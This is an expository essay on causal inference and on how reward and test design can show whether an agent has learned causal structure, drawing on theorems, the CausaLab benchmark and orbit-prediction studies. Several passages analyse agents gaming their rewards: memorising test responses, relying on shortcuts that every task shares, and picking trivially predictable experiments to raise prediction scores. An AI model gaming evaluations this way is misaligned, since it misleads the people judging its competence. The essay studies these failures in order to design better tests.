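Suppose X is 0 or 1 with equal probability, and Y matches it 90% of the time. In one model X causes Y, and in the other Y causes X. Under either model, recording a pair takes 1 bit for the cause and an average of −0.9 log₂ 0.9 − 0.1 log₂ 0.1 = 0.469 bits for the effect, or 1.469 bits in total. Because the total is the same, passive data can't show which model is right, as with the weather and the barometer.

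Now suppose someone sets X from outside and asks for a forecast of Y. If Y causes X, setting X does not affect Y, which is still 0 or 1 with equal probability. The correct model's average log loss is 1 bit per forecast. The model in which X causes Y still assigns a 90% probability to Y matching X, but they match in only half the trials, so its average log loss is 0.5 × 0.152 + 0.5 × 3.322 = 1.737 bits.

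| What is scored | Loss of "X causes Y" | Loss of "Y causes X" |
|---|---|---|
| Passive pairs | 1.469 bits | 1.469 bits |
| Y under do(X), when Y causes X | 1.737 bits | 1 bit |
| Y under do(X), when X causes Y | 0.469 bits | 1 bit |

Odds of 100 to 1 correspond to 6.64 bits of evidence. Reaching those odds takes an average of about nine trials if Y causes X, and about 13 if X causes Y.

Setting X alone does not always reveal the causal structure, because Y stays unchanged both when Y causes X and when a hidden variable causes both. To tell these cases apart, someone has to set Y as well. X will match Y nine times in ten if Y causes X, but only half the time if a hidden variable causes both. An agent tested only on do(X) could therefore have the wrong model and still get the best possible score.

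### What observation cannot settle

The two-variable case is typical. *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference* (Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues, 2022) divides questions about a system into three layers: what we would see, what would happen if we did something, and what would have happened if we had acted differently. Its causal hierarchy theorem states that for almost any structural causal model, complete knowledge of one layer does not settle every question in the layer above. "Almost any" means that a model drawn at random from any smooth distribution has zero probability of being an exception. Between observation and intervention there are no exceptions, so for every model there is another model that fits the same observations perfectly but predicts a different result for some intervention.

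Observed outcomes can differ seriously from the outcomes of an intervention. In one example, a quarter of patients have a hidden resistance to a disease, and doctors mostly give a drug to patients with a symptom that only resistant people show. About 74% of treated patients survive, compared with 32% of untreated ones. But if everyone took the drug, only 25% would survive, and if nobody took it, 40% would. The drug looks effective because doctors mostly give it to people who were likely to survive anyway.

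The theorem does not show that causal knowledge always requires intervention. Bareinboim and colleagues stress that observations can support causal conclusions when combined with assumptions about the graph. Mikhalevich, in *Intervention and Experiment*, uses studies from several sciences to dispute both that intervention is necessary for finding causal structure and that it produces better evidence. This is a fair objection to treating experiments as the only route to causes, but the premise is only that some models can't be distinguished without them. The assumptions that would replace an experiment are also hard to justify for a system that nobody understands yet.

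### Counting experiments

Eberhardt, Glymour and Scheines (2012), in *On the Number of Experiments Sufficient and in the Worst Case Necessary*, worked out how many experiments it takes to find the whole graph. In each experiment, someone randomises a chosen set of variables and observes the rest. What this reveals about a pair of variables depends on which of them the experimenter randomised:

- Randomising one of the pair shows whether it directly affects the other.
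- Randomising neither shows whether there is a direct link, but not necessarily its direction.
- Randomising both removes any link between them, so it shows nothing.

Every pair therefore needs either a test in each direction or a test in one direction plus a test for a link. With four variables, three experiments are enough:

| Pair | Randomise A and B | Randomise A and C | Randomise nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
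| A, B | Nothing | Does A affect B? | Is there a link? |
| A, C | Does A affect C? | Nothing | Is there a link? |
| A, D | Does A affect D? | Does A affect D? | Is there a link? |
| B, C | Does B affect C? | Does C affect B? | Is there a link? |
| B, D | Does B affect D? | Is there a link? | Is there a link? |
| C, D | Is there a link? | Does C affect D? | Is there a link? |

Without the passive run in the last column, no one could tell whether B affects A or has no link to it.

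An experimenter who can randomise any number of variables at once can identify the causal relations among N variables in at most log₂ N + 1 experiments, with the logarithm rounded down. In the worst case, all of those experiments are necessary. An experimenter who can randomise only one variable at a time may need N − 1. For 1,024 variables, the worst case is 11 experiments with no limit, 191 with a limit of 16 variables at a time, and 1,023 with a limit of one. So an agent with limited control over its world may need far more experiments than one that can set everything at once.

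These figures count kinds of experiment, not trials. Eberhardt and colleagues assume that each experiment provides enough data to show exactly which variables depend on which. They also assume that there are no feedback loops, biased samples or hidden common causes, and that the dependencies in the data exactly match the graph. The dial whose warming and cooling effects cancel out would violate that last condition.

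The experimenter must also be able to set the right variables. As Annabi pointed out, an agent can set only some variables, so it needs another method to find the causal links among the rest.

### Hidden causes

Eberhardt and colleagues conjectured that N single-variable experiments would always be enough, even with hidden variables. Eberhardt (2013) reached a more pessimistic conclusion in *Experimental Indistinguishability of Causal Structures*. In a passage that Pepinsky (2014) quotes in *Single-intervention Experiments and Causal Discovery*, Eberhardt writes that single-variable experiments are not enough without a further assumption about the form of the equations, and that the experimenter would otherwise need many experiments that each set a large number of variables at once.

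Even every possible experiment on a set of variables can fail to identify the causal structure among them. Eberhardt constructs two models of three observed variables, x, y and z, that make the same predictions for all such experiments, although x is a direct cause of z in only one model. The difference shows up only when the experimenter also sets two hidden variables. He takes this as an objection to accounts that define causes by interventions without stating their other assumptions.

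A simpler example from Bareinboim and colleagues shows how this can happen. Half of all patients survive, whether or not they receive a treatment. In one model, the treatment does nothing to anyone. In the other, a hidden trait divides patients equally into those who survive only with the treatment and those who survive only without it. Both models predict 50% survival in every trial, so a reward for predicting the results can't distinguish them. But under the first model, a patient who took the treatment and died would have died anyway, while under the second, the treatment was fatal. A doctor who could measure the hidden trait would soon find out which model was right.

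Varied interventions therefore single out the true model only if experimenters can intervene on the variables that matter. Otherwise, interventions rule out some candidate models, often many, but leave several that no available test can tell apart. A designer can reward an agent for finding one of the remaining models, but has no grounds for claiming that the agent has recovered the mechanism.

### Success under every shift

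It remains to be shown that an agent that performs well has learned the model that the interventions identify. People often cite a 1970 theorem by Conant and Ashby, who concluded that every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system. Richens and Everitt point out that the theorem shows only that some optimal regulator responds to each state of the system in a fixed way, and that response could be the same for every state.

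Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, study an agent whose payoff depends on its decision and on variables in its environment. Someone intervenes on those variables and tells the agent how, and the agent has to choose a policy without practising under the new conditions. An intervention can fix a variable, shift it, swap its values, or pick one of these changes at random. Richens and Everitt prove that, for almost all such tasks, if the agent chooses optimally under every one of these interventions, an observer can use the agent's choices alone to reconstruct the causal graph and probabilities of all the variables that influence the payoff.

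The method works by finding the point at which the agent changes its mind. Suppose the agent bets on Y without seeing either variable and wins one point if it is right. An examiner announces that they will set Y to 0 with probability q, and will otherwise set X to 1 and leave Y alone. If p is the probability that Y = 1 when X is set to 1, then overall

P(Y = 1) = (1 − q)p.

The best bet is 1 while this is above one half, and 0 once it falls below. The observer raises q until the agent switches, and then calculates

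p = 1 / (2(1 − q)).

If X causes Y, p is 0.9 and the agent switches at q = 0.444. If Y causes X, p is 0.5 and the agent switches as soon as q exceeds zero. The observer can repeat this with other interventions, working back from the direct causes of the payoff to their causes.

Real agents make mistakes, so Richens and Everitt also consider an agent whose regret is at most δ. Regret is the average payoff an agent loses by not following the best policy. They prove that the errors in the reconstructed probabilities grow in proportion to δ when δ is small. In the betting example, the estimate of p lies between p/(1 + δ) and p/(1 − δ). If δ is 0.05 and the true p is 0.9, the estimate is between 0.86 and 0.95, which easily rules out 0.5. Richens and Everitt also prove the converse, that an approximately correct causal model is enough to find policies with low regret.

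If an agent knows the best response to every intervention, its bets on Y reveal the causal relations among all the variables upstream of Y, including ones it never observes. It may seem obvious that such an agent knows a lot about interventions, but it is surprising that bets on Y alone reveal this much.

### What the theorem assumes

Richens and Everitt assume that the agent's decision doesn't change the environmental variables that affect its payoff. A doctor who assesses a patient's risk meets this condition, but most reinforcement learners don't, because their actions change the state of the world. Richens and Everitt expected that they could drop the condition. *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (2026) cites Ceriscioli and Mohan (2025), who extend the result to some sequential decisions.

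The theorem also covers only "almost all" tasks. Its conclusion can fail if X changes how widely Y varies but not its average, and the payoff depends only on the average, because the best policy is then the same whatever happens to X. Such cases have probability zero if someone picks the task's parameters at random. But engineers often build systems to keep an average steady, so these cases may be common in designed environments.

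Hidden variables are a more serious difficulty. The agent doesn't have to observe every common cause, but it must perform well when someone intervenes on any of them. A designer can't test interventions on a variable they don't know exists. The theorem therefore links success to causal knowledge but gives designers no way to check whether an agent has met its conditions in an unfamiliar system.

A LessWrong post, *summary of robust agents learn causal world model*, objects that real agents have to discover changes through their senses, while the agent in the theorem is told about them. One of the paper's authors replied in the comments that this makes the theorem stronger. Any agent that can adapt without being told about a change could also adapt if told, by ignoring the extra information, so the theorem applies to it too. This reply works for an agent that adapts well to every change. But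 some changes don't affect what an agent observes, and no agent could respond well to those without being told.

### Agents that reach many goals

Another theorem varies the agent's goals rather than its environment. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, study agents that can follow sequences of instructions, such as going to one place, doing something there and then going somewhere else. A goal has depth n if it involves up to n such steps, and it can offer a choice between sequences. The environment has a finite number of states, and the agent can observe each state and reach it from any other. The transition probabilities don't change over time, and the agent has at least two actions available.

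Suppose that for every goal of depth n, the agent succeeds at least 1 − δ times as often as the best possible agent. Let P be the true probability that a given action leads from one state to another. An observer can then use the agent's choices to estimate P with an error of at most

√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ).

An agent's choices can reveal a probability. Suppose a robot has to push a door 100 times and can commit either to the goal that the door opens at most k times or to the goal that it opens more than k times. If the robot switches from the second goal to the first when k reaches about 70, the door probably opens about 70% of the time. A longer series of pushes gives a more precise estimate, so the error shrinks as the depth n grows. For P = 0.5 and δ = 0.1, the maximum error is about 0.07 at depth 101 and 0.007 at depth 10,001.

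Whether success requires a model depends heavily on how far ahead an agent's goals lie. Richens and colleagues prove that if an agent pursues only goals it must reach with its very next action, its choices needn't reveal anything useful about the probabilities that govern its environment, even if it acts perfectly. An agent with no model of its world could therefore earn a reward for immediate results.

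In an experiment, agents trained in a random environment with 20 states and five actions all failed completely at some goals, which violated the theorem's conditions. The models extracted from their choices were still accurate on average, and became more accurate as the agents mastered deeper goals. This suggests that the result is fairly robust, at least in small environments. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the theorem to partially observed environments and requires success on a narrower set of goals.

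But this theorem guarantees less causal knowledge than the one about interventions. If X and Y both change within a single time step, the agent can plan perfectly from their joint probabilities without knowing which causes the other. Richens and colleagues conclude that adapting to changed environments requires strictly more knowledge than pursuing new goals in the same environment. So a designer who wants to reward causal discovery should vary the environment as well as the goal.

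### Passing a finite test

Both theorems assume an agent that succeeds across a whole range of cases, but a test can cover only some of them. If an intervention can leave each of ten switches alone, reverse it, fix it on or fix it off, there are 4¹⁰, or 1,048,576, combinations, not counting random mixtures of them. An agent that passes 300 randomly chosen combinations probably fails on fewer than 1% of the total, but that could still be thousands.

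These failures may all come from one missing piece of structure. Suppose the agent is wrong whenever switches 1 to 4 are all fixed on, which happens in one combination out of 256. The agent then has a 31% chance of passing all 300 tests. Richens and Everitt's theorem requires low regret under every intervention, which a good average score doesn't establish. The designer can improve the test by choosing combinations on which plausible models disagree. If the agent chooses its own tests, it can avoid the four switches.

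An agent could also memorise its responses. If its memory covered every intervention, the theorem would still apply, and an observer could reconstruct the right graph from the stored answers. Richens and Everitt describe such a policy as "informationally equivalent" to a causal model. The LessWrong post argues that calling this a world model is misleading, because the theorem doesn't establish whether the agent uses a model when it decides. It also points out that the observer chooses the variables, so the same agent could yield one graph of sodium intake and blood pressure, and another of diet and life expectancy.

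Richens and colleagues similarly concede that the later theorem shows that the agent's policy contains a model, but not that the agent plans with it. For a reward based on behaviour, whether the agent plans with a model matters less than whether its memorised responses are complete, because an agent with gaps in its memory can score as well on the test as one without gaps and then fail on the next case.

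The theorems also don't show that rewarding success will produce a causal model. Richens and Everitt note that an agent can't learn a model that its training data don't determine. If it has seen only passively observed pairs of X and Y, and gets no data from the changed environment, it can't work out which causes the other without further assumptions, however large the reward. It may be able to if it can observe X after an intervention on Y, because the intervention changes the distribution of X only if Y is a cause of X. A test that is hard to game may therefore be impossible to pass honestly unless the designer gives the agent enough experience to learn from.

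### Interventions that miss their target

The two-variable test worked because setting X had no other effect. Suppose Y causes X, but the device that sets X sometimes also knocks Y into the same position. If this happens in 20% of trials, Y matches X 60% of the time. An agent that forecasts a match with probability 0.6 loses 0.971 bits per trial, slightly less than the 1 bit lost by an agent with the correct model, so the agent that has learned about the device earns the higher reward.

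With a clumsier device, even the original wrong model can fit the results better than the correct one. It gives a match a probability of 90%, and it fits better once the true match rate rises above 73%, which happens when the device disturbs Y in more than 46.5% of trials. Running more trials then only strengthens the evidence for the wrong model.

The best remedy is to set X in several ways. A finger, a magnet and a motor are unlikely to disturb Y in the same way, so an effect that appears with only one of them probably comes from the method. But the designer has to choose the methods before seeing the results, to avoid the circular tests that Jørgensen and colleagues described.

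### Links too weak or rare to matter

An agent with low regret may still lack some of the causal graph. Suppose Y = 1 with probability 0.52 when X is set to 1, and with probability 0.48 when X is set to 0. An agent that treats Y as a fair coin unaffected by X loses at most 0.04 points per bet on average by ignoring the link. If the designer accepts a regret of 0.05, this agent passes. Richens and Everitt therefore guarantee only a partial graph for imperfect agents, with some weak links missing.

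Rare events raise the same problem in the theorem about goals. If an action causes an explosion 1% of the time, then at depth 101 with δ = 0.1 the estimate of that probability can be off by 1.5 percentage points. This error is larger than the probability itself, so the agent's success doesn't rule out that it has learned that explosions never happen. Success at deeper goals would reduce the possible error.

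A small effect on the test's payoff can still matter for science or safety, so the designer may want to require lower regret, which takes more precise measurement. In the example with the weak link, reducing the standard error of the agent's win rate to one percentage point takes about 2,500 bets for each intervention in the test.

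## What transfer to new tasks shows

An agent that has memorised every setting of the ten-switch panel has no answers for a different panel. Transfer tests are meant to detect this kind of failure, and what passing one shows depends on how the new tasks differ from the old ones.

Suppose an agent predicts whether a robot arm can lift a block. During training, the blocks weighed 1 to 5 kilograms, larger blocks were always heavier, and the arm could lift up to 4 kilograms. A designer could then test the agent in four ways:

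| What is new | Example | What a pass rules out |
|---|---|---|
| Values | Blocks of 0.5 and 7 kilograms | The agent memorised the training blocks |
| Combinations | Large hollow blocks and small lead ones | It judges weight by size |
| Mechanisms | A stronger motor | It learned a fixed limit of 4 kilograms |
| Goals | Predicting which of two blocks will tip a balance | It learned only which blocks lift |

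Passing one of these tests doesn't rule out the explanations in the other rows. An agent that judges weight by size will do well on blocks of 0.5 and 7 kilograms if the heavier one is also larger. The test with the stronger motor is fair only if the agent is told about the change or can make a few attempts, because nobody can say what a new motor will lift without knowing its force or trying it.

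The causal curiosity robot did well with blocks heavier than any in its training, which shows that it could transfer what it had learned to new values of a variable, here weight. Coping with a changed mechanism would be stronger evidence of causal knowledge, and Richens and colleagues found it more demanding even than pursuing new goals.

### How fast a model adapts

How quickly an agent recovers from a changed mechanism can also be evidence about its model. In *A Meta-Transfer Objective for Learning to Disentangle Causal Mechanisms*, Bengio, Deleu and colleagues (2019) proposed choosing between causal models by how well each predicts while adapting to changed data.

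They give the example of rain, which causes people to open umbrellas. Suppose it rains on half of all days, and people open umbrellas on 90% of wet days and 10% of dry ones. A rain-first model stores the chance of rain and the chance of open umbrellas on wet and dry days. An umbrella-first model stores the chance of open umbrellas and the chance of rain when umbrellas are open and when they are not. Both fit the records equally well. Then the climate changes so that it rains on only 20% of days, but people still open umbrellas at the same rates on wet and dry days.

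| Model | Stored probability | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rain-first | Rain | 0.50 | 0.20 |
| Rain-first | Umbrellas on a wet day | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Rain-first | Umbrellas on a dry day | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Umbrella-first | Umbrellas | 0.50 | 0.26 |
| Umbrella-first | Rain when umbrellas are open | 0.90 | 0.69 |
| Umbrella-first | Rain when umbrellas are closed | 0.10 | 0.03 |

If each variable can take two values, the correct model has one number to relearn and the wrong model has three. With N values, the counts are N − 1 and N² − 1, which are 9 and 99 when N is 10.

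Bengio and colleagues tested this with N = 10 in 10,000 simulated runs, changing the distribution of the cause each time. The correct model usually adapted faster. The gap was widest during the first 10 to 20 examples and later disappeared, because a model with the wrong direction can still learn the new probabilities given enough data. A test of adaptation speed therefore has to use few examples.

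To turn this into a training signal, they add up each model's log-loss while it adapts. Adding up the losses is safer than rewarding improvement, which would favour a model that starts badly. If p is the learner's belief that A causes B, and L is the probability that each model gave to the new data as it adapted, each episode moves p towards a value p′ that satisfies

p′ / (1 − p′) = p / (1 − p) × L(A causes B) / L(B causes A).

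This is the same likelihood-ratio rule that determines how far a passed test should shift an opinion. The learner started at even odds and, within 500 episodes, assigned the right direction a probability near 1 without any information about what had changed. A designer could therefore use this signal without knowing the true graph.

### When the wrong model adapts faster

The number of parameters that must change only partly explains how fast a model adapts. Le Priol, Bengio and colleagues (2020) showed in *An Analysis of the Adaptation Speed of Causal Models* that under stochastic gradient descent, the usual training method, adaptation time depends mainly on how far the parameters have to move. If the change affects the cause, the wrong model starts at least K times as far from its target as the correct model, measured by squared distance, where K is the number of values each variable can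 take. If the change affects the effect, the wrong model can start closer.

Suppose a new fashion leads people to open umbrellas on 99% of days, whatever the weather. The rain-first model has to change two numbers, from 0.90 and 0.10 to 0.99. The umbrella-first model has to change three: its 0.50 becomes 0.99, and its 0.90 and 0.10 both become 0.50. But if we measure distance as the sum of squared changes in log-odds, the distance is 51.9 for the rain-first model and only 30.8 for the umbrella-first model. The wrong model has the shorter distance because it stores the overall frequency of umbrellas once, while the correct model stores separate frequencies for wet and dry days and has to change both. For the change in climate, the distances are 1.9 for the rain-first model and 4.9 for the umbrella-first model.

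Le Priol and colleagues found the same reversal in simulations with 20 values per variable. The correct model still did better on average when they mixed interventions on causes and effects equally. When they generated the starting distributions differently, the correct model had a slight advantage after interventions on the cause, and neither model had a consistent advantage after interventions on the effect. Interventions on the cause therefore give a more reliable signal, but a designer who doesn't yet know which variable is the cause can't deliberately choose them.

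Later results also suggest that adaptation speed is a weak signal. *On the Generalization and Adaption Performance of Causal Models* (2022) reports that causal models adapted only slightly faster than other modular models. They differed more clearly in concentrating their updates in the modules that the intervention had affected. *Efficiently Disentangle Causal Representations* (2022) infers the causal direction from the models' loss on the changed data instead of comparing adaptation speeds, which takes a lot of training.

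The whole approach shares Annabi's assumption that only a few mechanisms change at a time. In *Dynamic Sparsity*, Pandaram, Hollenstein and colleagues (2025) examined the related assumption that each variable depends on only a few others, using eight simulated control tasks. In four tasks, every part of the simulated state influenced every other part at some point. In the other four, only 5% to 19% of the possible influences never occurred. Most independence was temporary, as when a robot finger briefly lost contact with the object it was spinning. This is only indirect evidence about how many mechanisms change at a time, because a mechanism with many inputs can still change on its own. But in a body where almost everything affects everything else, changing the mass of one limb would probably change many mechanisms at once.

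### Two crystals with the same hidden equations

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CausaLab*, scored transfer and mechanism recovery separately. In each episode, an agent based on a large language model works in a simulated laboratory with crystals that have properties such as temperature, radiation and resonance frequency. The program draws a new causal graph and new equations each time, so the agent can't rely on facts about real crystals. A very small example might be:

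- Temperature = 20 + 2 × Radiation
- Frequency = 100 + 3 × Temperature

The agent starts with a few records of earlier measurements. It can then experiment on one crystal, the manipulator crystal, by adjusting one property at a time. Finally, it has to predict the frequency of a second crystal, the reactor crystal, which follows the same equations but has different property values. The agent can see all the reactor crystal's other properties. At every step, it also writes down the causal links it believes in and its current equation for frequency.

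The experiments are slightly weaker than do(X = x). If the agent sets the temperature to 50, the program replaces the 20 in the first equation but keeps the effect of radiation. With radiation at 20, the temperature becomes 90.

Yang and colleagues measured how often the agent predicted the right frequency and compared its stated graph with the true one. The graph score is again an F1, which here penalises both missing links and false ones. For OpenAI's GPT-5.2-high on graphs of six variables, the results included:

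| Evidence available | Correct predictions | Graph F1 |
|---|---|---|
| 20 records, no experiments | 92% | 0.47 |
| 5 records, up to 20 experiments | 80% | 0.80 |
| No records, up to 20 experiments | 82% | 0.31 |

The agent with the best predictions had a much worse graph than the agent that could both observe and experiment. This is possible because predicting the second crystal's frequency doesn't require the whole graph. In the small example, an agent that sees a temperature of 60 can calculate a frequency of 280 without knowing that radiation affects temperature. It would need both equations to predict that raising radiation by 5 would raise the frequency by 30, but the task doesn't include questions like this. The task tests whether the agent can apply one equation to new values, and passive records may be enough to learn that equation.

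Prediction accuracy and the graph score also diverged in other versions of the task. When Yang and colleagues allowed frequency to influence other properties, frequency had fewer direct causes to identify. The prediction accuracy of the smaller model, GPT-5-mini, then rose from 24% to 36% on six-variable graphs, while its graph score fell from 0.63 to 0.39. When they added hidden disturbances that did not act directly on frequency, accuracy on four-variable graphs stayed close to its usual 48%, but the graph score fell from 0.79 to between 0.61 and 0.70. Disturbances that could affect frequency directly reduced accuracy to between 26% and 40%.

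Larger graphs were also harder. With two records and a budget of experiments, GPT-5.2-high predicted every frequency correctly on three-variable graphs but only 64% of them on seven-variable graphs. OpenAI has since released stronger models, so these figures are not a limit on what language models can do.

### Supplied experiments and unused ones

To test whether an agent fails because it chooses uninformative experiments, Yang and colleagues did not let GPT-5-mini experiment and instead gave it the results of a well-chosen series of experiments that left few candidate graphs. On four-variable graphs, its accuracy rose from 48% to 90%, but its graph score fell from 0.79 to 0.73. On six-variable graphs, its accuracy rose from 24% to 44%, but its graph score fell from 0.63 to 0.57.

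Yang and colleagues conclude that the model used the supplied results like extra observations, to fit the frequency equation, and that these results could not replace experiments the agent chose itself. Predictions became much more accurate, but the graph did not improve. Its score fell slightly, though with one run on each of 50 graphs, the fall might be due to chance.

On graphs of four and five variables, GPT-5-mini also stopped early, leaving about half its experiments unused in both successful and failed runs. In the failed runs, its final hypothesis often contradicted the data it had already collected. Yang and colleagues then had the agent check its hypothesis against those data before answering, and accuracy on four-variable graphs rose from 48% to 60% (from 24 to 30 correct answers out of 50). With a sample this small, the result needs replication. Still, the check requires no new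 experiments, and a designer could add one like it to almost any reward.

### Does a low graph score just mean poor reporting?

An agent might know the causal links but fail to write them down. Some CausaLab results support this explanation. When GPT-5.2-high had experiments but no records on four-variable graphs, it predicted 98% to 100% of frequencies correctly, but its stated links into frequency scored only 0.24 to 0.33. Equations that poor could not produce correct answers so consistently, so the agent must have used something better than what it wrote down. Yang and colleagues describe agents that only experiment as weak on both measures, which doesn't fit these runs. GPT-5-mini had a milder version of the same problem with the supplied experiments, getting 90% of its predictions right while its stated links into frequency scored only 0.74.

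The 92% result is harder to interpret. GPT-5.2-high's frequency equations were perfect in those runs, and every link it stated was real, but it left out about two thirds of the links in the graph. It may have ignored links it didn't need. It may also have been right to leave them out, because passive records often aren't enough to tell which of two properties causes the other. An agent that overlooked a link would get the same score as one that was properly unsure about it.

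However, the same model, using the same format, scored 0.80 when it had both records and experiments, which is hard to explain if it was poor at describing graphs. Reports can also make an agent look better informed than it is. On four-variable graphs, GPT-5.2-high's stated graphs scored 0.96, although its experiments left an average of 3.6 candidate structures. It may have guessed well or used the fact that the equations were linear.

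The low graph scores show a real gap between predicting and recovering the mechanism, but they don't measure its size accurately. A designer could measure it better by asking the agent questions whose answers depend on the missing links, such as what conductivity will be after radiation rises by 10. An agent that knows the link can answer correctly even if it never draws the graph.

### Predicting orbits without learning gravity

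*What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) uses a test called an inductive bias probe, which doesn't depend on a model's reports. The researchers train an already trained model a little more on a small new dataset, then look at its predictions for cases outside that dataset. Many answers are consistent with a small dataset, so the predictions show the model's inductive bias, which is its tendency to treat certain situations as alike.

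Vafa and colleagues tested transfer in models trained to predict moves in the board game Othello. Different sequences of moves can lead to the same board, so they assigned each board a random label, 0 or 1, and trained each model on a few examples. A model that relies on the board should give the same label to two games in the same position, and often give different labels to games in different positions. On scales where 1 is perfect, a transformer (the kind of network behind most language models) trained on Othello scored 0.70 for the first property and 0.62 for the second. A transformer with no Othello training scored 0.71 and 0.84. Learning to predict moves had not made the models rely more on the board when learning new tasks, even though the top predictions of the Othello-trained models were legal about 90% of the time.

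The models seemed instead to group boards by their legal next moves. When Vafa and colleagues trained a model to draw the whole board, it often misplaced discs but still drew a board with exactly the right legal moves.

Their other example was planetary motion. They trained a transformer with 109 million parameters on ten million simulated sequences of positions. It transferred successfully to new values, predicting orbits almost perfectly in solar systems it had never seen, with an R² above 0.9999 (1 means no error). They then trained the model on a new goal, predicting the gravitational force on each planet, using 1% of the true forces in our solar system as training data. Its force predictions were poor.

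Vafa and colleagues trained the model further on 10,000 solar systems, then searched for the formula that best described its predictions. Under Newton's law, the force is proportional to m₁m₂/r², where m₁ and m₂ are the masses of the two bodies and r is the distance between them. The search found a different formula in each of five samples of solar systems, including one in which the force was proportional to cos(cos(2.19m₁)). For a comparison model that received the true masses, positions and velocities, the search found Newton's law every time.

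The comparison favored that model. A planet's mass has almost no effect on its path around a much heavier sun, so the transformer may not have been able to work out the masses from the positions alone. But this doesn't easily explain why three of its five formulas left out distance.

### A different explanation of the orbit result

*From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) attributes part of the failure to how the transformer received its data. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and given each bin its own code, so the model had to learn which bins were adjacent. Liu and colleagues found that it had learned this only roughly. They used ordinary coordinates instead and added noise to the training inputs so that small errors would not build up.

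What their transformers learned depended on how many past positions they could use. Liu and colleagues examined the networks' internal activity and found that a model with 100 positions represented the shape of the ellipse, as in Kepler's description of orbits. A model with only the last two positions represented the gravitational force. Two positions are enough because, for a short time step Δt,

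next position ≈ 2rₜ − rₜ₋₁ − GM(Δt)² rₜ/|rₜ|³,

where rₜ is the planet's current position relative to the sun, G is the gravitational constant and M is the sun's mass. The first two terms continue the planet's present motion, and the last one bends it towards the sun.

The model that fitted ellipses made more accurate long-range predictions, so a reward for predicting ordinary orbits would favour it. Liu and colleagues speculate that the force-based model would cope better with unfamiliar situations, but they did not test this. It might do so if, for example, a passing star knocked a planet onto a new path. An ellipse fitted to the last 100 positions would mostly describe the old orbit for some time. Once the star had gone, the force equation would need only two positions from the new path to work again.

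### Shortcuts that every task shares

An Othello model that tracks only legal moves can play any number of new games if each task asks only for a legal move, so more tasks of this kind can't show that it tracks nothing else. It would probably fail if asked which colour had more discs on the board. Vafa and colleagues tested models on that question and two similar ones, and models that did better on their probe also did better on these tasks.

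In the lifting example, more tasks don't help to distinguish an agent that senses weight from one that goes by colour if all the heavy blocks are dark and all the light ones are pale. Both agents will pass each task equally often, so each pass has a likelihood ratio of 1, and so do fifty passes combined. If a designer repaints ten blocks dark or pale at random, the agent that goes by colour has a 1 in 1,024 chance of judging all ten correctly. If agents that sense weight do so 90% of the time, passing this one test has a likelihood ratio of about 920.

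Repainting the blocks is an intervention on colour. A transfer test is therefore most useful when the new tasks deliberately break a relation that held throughout training. CausaLab does not do this for the direct causes of frequency. It always shows them on the second crystal, so fitting the frequency equation works in every episode, whether or not the agent knows how the other properties affect each other.

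A designer can break only the relations they think of. If all the tasks come from one program, they may share regularities that nobody noticed, such as a camera that is always to the left of the heavier block. A single shortcut is less likely to work in every task if different people write the tasks and use different equipment. Shared shortcuts are a separate problem from overfitting, since an agent can use one the first time it sees the test.

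### Failing with the right structure

An agent can also know the mechanism and still fail to transfer it, for example because it has the right graph but the wrong numbers. When Yang and colleagues replaced CausaLab's linear equations with quadratic ones on the same four-variable graphs, GPT-5-mini's accuracy fell from 48% to 24%. Its score for identifying which properties had no causes rose from 0.56 to 0.83, but its score for the terms and coefficients of the frequency equation fell from 0.59 to 0.25.

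Other failures have even less to do with causal knowledge. A robot that knows how weight affects lifting may misjudge a block under unfamiliar lighting, or drop it because the new gripper is slippery. In the umbrella example, a model with the right causal direction adapted more slowly when the fashion changed. If reward depends only on success at the new task, all these agents may earn less than one with a good shortcut.

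A failed transfer test is often weaker evidence than a pass. Suppose 60% of agents that have found the structure pass a test, compared with 10% of those that haven't. A pass then makes the odds that an agent has found the structure 6 times higher, while a failure divides them by only 2.25 (0.9/0.4).

Designers can learn more from a failure by removing one difficulty at a time. They could give the robot the block's exact weight instead of a camera image, or ask it to predict the lift without performing it. If the robot then succeeds, it probably had trouble seeing or gripping the block. If it still predicts that a motor twice as strong will lift no more, it probably never learned how force and weight determine what the arm can lift.

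## Choosing easy experiments

An agent that investigates an unfamiliar system has to choose its own experiments. If it earns a point for every prediction that comes true, it will score highest by choosing experiments whose outcomes it already knows.

Suppose an agent is studying a machine with a button and a lamp. It has two theories, which it considers equally likely. In one, pressing the button lights the lamp 90% of the time. In the other, it does so only 10% of the time. The agent can press the button, toss a coin, or drop a ball in front of a camera, which records the fall 99% of the time. Its average reward per experiment depends on what the designer pays for:

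| Experiment | Correct predictions | Surprise | Information gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drop the ball | 0.99 | 0.08 bits | 0 bits |
| Press the button | 0.5 | 1 bit | 0.53 bits |
| Toss the coin | 0.5 | 1 bit | 0 bits |

Surprise here is the agent's log-loss. Information gain is the expected reduction in its uncertainty about which theory is true. Pressing the button reduces that uncertainty from 1 bit to 0.47 bits, because whatever the lamp does, one theory ends up with a probability of 90% and the other 10%. The ball and the coin behave the same way under both theories, so observing them doesn't help the agent tell which theory is true.

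An agent rewarded for correct predictions should keep dropping the ball forever. Planning ahead doesn't change this, because even an agent that knows which theory is true predicts the lamp correctly only 90% of the time. A reward for surprise brings back the noise-seeking problem, because the coin never becomes predictable. Of these three rewards, only a reward for information gain gives the agent a reason to press the button.

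### Honest answers to easy questions

A designer might hope to solve the problem with a better way of scoring predictions. Under a proper scoring rule, a forecaster gets the best expected score by stating what it really believes. Log-loss is one such rule. Another is the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, counted as 1 or 0. If the agent believes that an outcome has probability p but states q, its expected Brier loss is

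p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = (q − p)² + p(1 − p).

The first term on the right is zero only if the agent is honest. The second depends only on which question the agent is answering, and is 0.25 for the button and the coin and 0.0099 for the ball. When someone else sets the question, the agent can't change the second term, so it can improve its score only by being honest. But if the agent sets the question, it can cut its loss by a factor of 25 by choosing the ball. Log-loss has the same weakness.

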